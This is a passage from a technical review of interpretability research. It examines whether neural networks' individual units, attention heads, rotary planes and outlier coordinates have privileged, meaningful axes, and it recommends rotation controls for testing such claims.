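A related earlier paper, *Soft Matching Distance*, tested image classifiers in more detail. Matching scores fell steadily as the axes of one network rotated, in both early and late layers. This held across random seeds, architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and training datasets. The effect is visible in the first layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, where the native filters are edge detectors and a random rotation turns them into patterns with little trace of edges.

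The same paper identifies a flaw in scores that let target units share a partner. Suppose two three-unit networks score 0 with each other, and a third network contains copies of all six units. The third scores a perfect 1 with each of the others. Wide networks therefore tend to score high whatever they are compared with. De Varda and colleagues' score has this flaw, which makes raw scores a poor guide to which models resemble each other most. The flaw can't explain their main result, though, because rotation leaves the width unchanged.

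De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require more reuse of the same units than perception does, since one hidden state has to support grammar, meaning and reasoning at once. A simpler explanation is that the two studies measured different kinds of layers. Convolutional classifiers typically apply a ReLU to each unit, whereas no activation function is applied to the coordinates of a language model's residual stream. Godfrey and colleagues' results support this explanation, because without the ReLU on the residual path, ResNet-50's units were no easier to interpret than rotated ones. Measuring the hidden units of language models and the residual streams of vision transformers with the same score would distinguish the two explanations.

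Convergent axes might also help a network perform its task. Among the 180 image classifiers in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, at every layer tested, those trained to match a reference network's axes were more accurate than those trained to avoid them, and the difference grew with depth. However, the comparison has no neutral group, so the added alignment term may have harmed the networks that avoided the reference without helping those that matched it. The term also measures similarity between whole populations of units, so avoiding the reference could have disrupted more than the choice of axes. A fairer test would penalize only axis alignment while holding rotation-invariant similarity fixed.

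Robinson (2025) reports that the emergence of specialized units resembling those in the brain depends on properties of training and not strictly on architecture. ReLU could still play a role, since an activation function makes certain axes special but does not determine what the units on them will represent.

### Matching units between training runs

Long before researchers applied the question to language models, they asked whether separately trained networks learn the same units. *Convergent Learning* (2015) reordered the units of one network to match another's as closely as possible. It measured similarity by correlation and checked the results with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships.

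Brown and colleagues applied the correlation approach to image classifiers up to 32 times as wide as a standard ResNet20. The match between units from different runs stayed almost constant as width increased. In an infinitely wide network, the randomness of initialization would average out and two runs should produce the same units, but there was no sign of this at practical widths.

Most surprisingly, Brown and colleagues found that two trained networks matched each other less well than two untrained ones at all but the narrowest widths. This need not contradict the growth of the gap in Pythia, because Brown and colleagues measured the match itself, while de Varda and colleagues measured how much of the match disappears under rotation. Untrained units may match well because they all respond to the same broad properties of the input, in which case rotated units would match equally well. Training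 can then make units more varied, which lowers the match, while making the native axes more distinctive.

The same experiments weaken another common argument for shared units, that two networks use the same basis if reordering their units and averaging their weights produces a network that still works. Such averaging succeeds more often in wide networks, but Brown and colleagues found that width also helped when they averaged networks without reordering the units, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Wide networks tolerate noise better, so they can still work after being averaged with a network whose units are quite different.

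In their rotation test, however, retraining could not undo a random rotation, and the damage was worse in deeper layers. So a classifier can use many different bases, but not every basis.

However, a network can inherit its basis from another. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them and trained the rest from a new random start. Copying two blocks was enough to make the second network's later units match the first's much better, in both ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Coordinates with the same number may well correspond, therefore, in two models fine-tuned from the same parent, unlike in two models trained independently.

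### Hard tasks and convergent units

The contravariance principle is one possible explanation for why independently trained networks would agree on units. Under this principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them are more alike. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this idea into theorems.

Two networks' layers are weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant offset) converts one into the other, so they can differ by a rotation. They are strongly aligned if each unit matches a single unit in the other network, apart from its scale, which doesn't allow rotations.

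Their first theorem is that two networks weakly aligned in two successive layers must be strongly aligned in the earlier one, provided that the task uses every unit. The proof for ReLU relies on the kink, or change of slope, in a unit's output where its input crosses zero. This kink carries over into the next layer, and an affine map cannot create or remove a kink. If affine maps relate the two networks both before and after the ReLU, the second network must have a unit that crosses zero on exactly the same inputs. Two affine functions with the same zeros are multiples of each other, so the two units agree up to scale.

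A unit counts as used only if its input crosses zero somewhere in the data and later layers read its output. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of this architecture can solve the task, and let d be the width of the layer. The share of matched units is then at least

m/d.

If a task needs 60 units and the layer has 100, at least 60% of them must match. With 600 units, the guarantee drops to 10%. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that widening a network did not make its units match those of another run more closely, since a very wide network is far from the minimal solution, where the theorem's guarantee is strongest.

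In a second group of theorems, Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two minimal networks are weakly aligned in their last layer, the alignment spreads backward through the earlier layers, a process they call zippering. They also prove approximate versions of both results, because real networks never agree exactly. Nobody knows m for a task like predicting text, so the theorem gives no numerical prediction for a particular network.

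De Varda and colleagues point out that the argument does not extend to the residual stream. Layers read from and write to the stream through linear maps, so its coordinates produce no kinks of their own. Two networks could match on every hidden unit of every MLP and still store the stream in bases that differ by an arbitrary rotation.

The stream's axes might still acquire meaning from the MLP units, because each stream coordinate receives a weighted sum of their outputs. Suppose 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance feed one coordinate. If all the weights are equal, the coordinate has a correlation of 0.1 with each unit. If one weight is 1 and the other 99 are 0.1, its correlation with the first unit is 0.71, so its tuning is largely that unit's. De Varda and colleagues propose that Adam's separate step sizes could produce such concentrated weights. If the units with the large weights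 converge across models, the coordinates they feed would then converge too. Nobody has yet checked whether the stream coordinates that match best across models are the ones with concentrated weights.

### What outlier coordinates carry

Outlier coordinates are the most conspicuous single coordinates in language models, and it's easy to overestimate what is known about them. It takes separate tests to show that a coordinate is large, that removing it hurts the model, and that it carries information about the input.

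| Claim | Suitable test | Result for a coordinate that is always 20 |
|---|---|---|
| It is large | Root-mean-square size | Large |
| The model needs its average value | Set it to zero | Possibly severe damage |
| The model needs its variation | Set it to its average | No effect |
| It is informative | Predict properties of new inputs from it | No better than guessing |

The second row causes the most confusion. An outlier shrinks all the other coordinates through RMSNorm, so setting it to zero enlarges them, by a factor of 3.3 in the earlier example with an outlier of 100. The model could then fail because the other coordinates are the wrong size, even if the deleted one carried no information.

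*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) found that disabling the LayerNorm gains and biases of a few outlier coordinates sharply reduced performance in BERT and several related models. These parameters make up less than 0.0001% of a model's weights, and language models usually tolerate the removal of many more. The experiment showed that the models depended on these coordinates, but not that the coordinates represented properties of the text.

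Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of the outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa was correlated with how often a token occurs in the training data. The outliers also contributed to an attention pattern that focuses on special tokens. These coordinates are therefore somewhat informative, though token frequency is a much cruder property than the grammatical and semantic features that people usually hope to find.

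A coordinate that barely varies can still affect a language model's predictions by favoring common words. In the last layer, the model computes a score for each possible next word as a weighted sum of the coordinates. A coordinate fixed at 20 adds 20 times a word's weight to that word's score. If common words have larger weights on this coordinate, it makes them more likely whatever the input. Macocco and colleagues described this role in 2025 for last-layer outliers in many modern language models, and found that the other coordinates cancel the effect when a rare word fits better. Such a coordinate has a clear function, but its value on a given sentence may reveal little about that sentence.

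In 2023, Rudman and colleagues made the stronger claim that in fine-tuned models, a single outlier coordinate was enough to perform the classification task with little error. But fine-tuning can make it easy to predict the label from an arbitrary axis. Suppose it adds the label to a 768-coordinate vector as +10 or −10 along a random direction. Each coordinate then typically shifts by about 0.36, up or down depending on the label. If the noise on each coordinate is only 0.1, most of them can predict the label almost perfectly. Repeating the test on coordinates of randomly rotated activations would show whether the outlier did better than an arbitrary axis.

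The report on DINOv3, a large vision model that Meta released in 2025, describes a few channels with very large values that persist across images and across patches within an image. Penalizing these values during training made the model worse, but removing the channels from the finished model did little harm. This differs so much from the *BERT Busters* result that the size of an outlier is not a reliable sign of its importance.

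The evidence best supports treating most persistent outliers as offsets that set the scale of other coordinates or favor common tokens, with some variation that reflects token frequency. It doesn't support treating them as detectors of particular concepts. We also can't infer anything from outliers about the other coordinates, which have a slight but consistent advantage over rotated axes.

### What to compute at each site

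A rotation control is informative only if it rotates the right set of coordinates. Testing whether axes are arbitrary requires the rotations that the architecture leaves free, while testing whether a block such as a head is arbitrary requires rotations that mix it with other blocks.

| Site | Statistics to compute | Rotation control |
|---|---|---|
| Residual coordinate | Single-coordinate scores, always compared with rotated axes | Rotate the whole stream, then repeat without the outliers |
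| MLP hidden unit | Responses, correlations and the effect of removing single units | Rotate the activations after the nonlinearity or product |
| Attention head | Attention weights, output after W_O, decoding accuracy, effect of removing the head | Rotate within the head to test its axes, across heads to test the block |
| Rotary plane | Product of query and key amplitudes, angle between query and key | Turn each plane by a random angle to test its axes, mix planes to test the division |

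Residual coordinates need the rotation control because the expected advantage of the native axes is small. Nineteen random rotations are enough to lower the chance of a false positive to one in 20, but the rotated bases must go through the same search as the native one. Among 4,096 independent coordinates, the one that best predicts an irrelevant property of 1,000 sentences will have a correlation of about 0.12 by chance. Held-out sentences reveal such chance correlations, and the rotation control then shows whether a real correlation depends on the axis. Standardizing the coordinates and leaving out the first token prevents a few extreme values from dominating the result. In removal experiments, the random directions should carry as much of the activations' squared length as the coordinate being tested.

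**MLP hidden units.** The activation function or the product already privileges these axes, so single-unit statistics are legitimate without further proof. The control instead tests whether a unit is easier to interpret than a random mixture of units. In gated layers, one should examine strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, and compare the sizes of different units only after accounting for the length of each output vector.

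The listed statistics for attention heads don't change when the basis inside a head changes, so they need no control for the choice of axes. To claim that coordinate 17 of a head's values detects something, a researcher has to show that it does so better than rotated axes from the same head. Testing whether the head itself is a natural unit requires comparing it with random subspaces of the same dimension, drawn from the combined values of all the heads.

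The two axes of a rotary plane can be rotated freely if their gains are equal, so a single-coordinate statistic should again exceed the values produced by rotating the plane through random angles. Each rotation must use the same angle for queries and keys, or the attention scores will change. To test the division into planes, one can rotate all the head's coordinates together, pair up the new axes and recompute the amplitudes. If large amplitudes belong to particular planes, this should spread them across the new planes. Both tests require queries and keys from before the position rotation.
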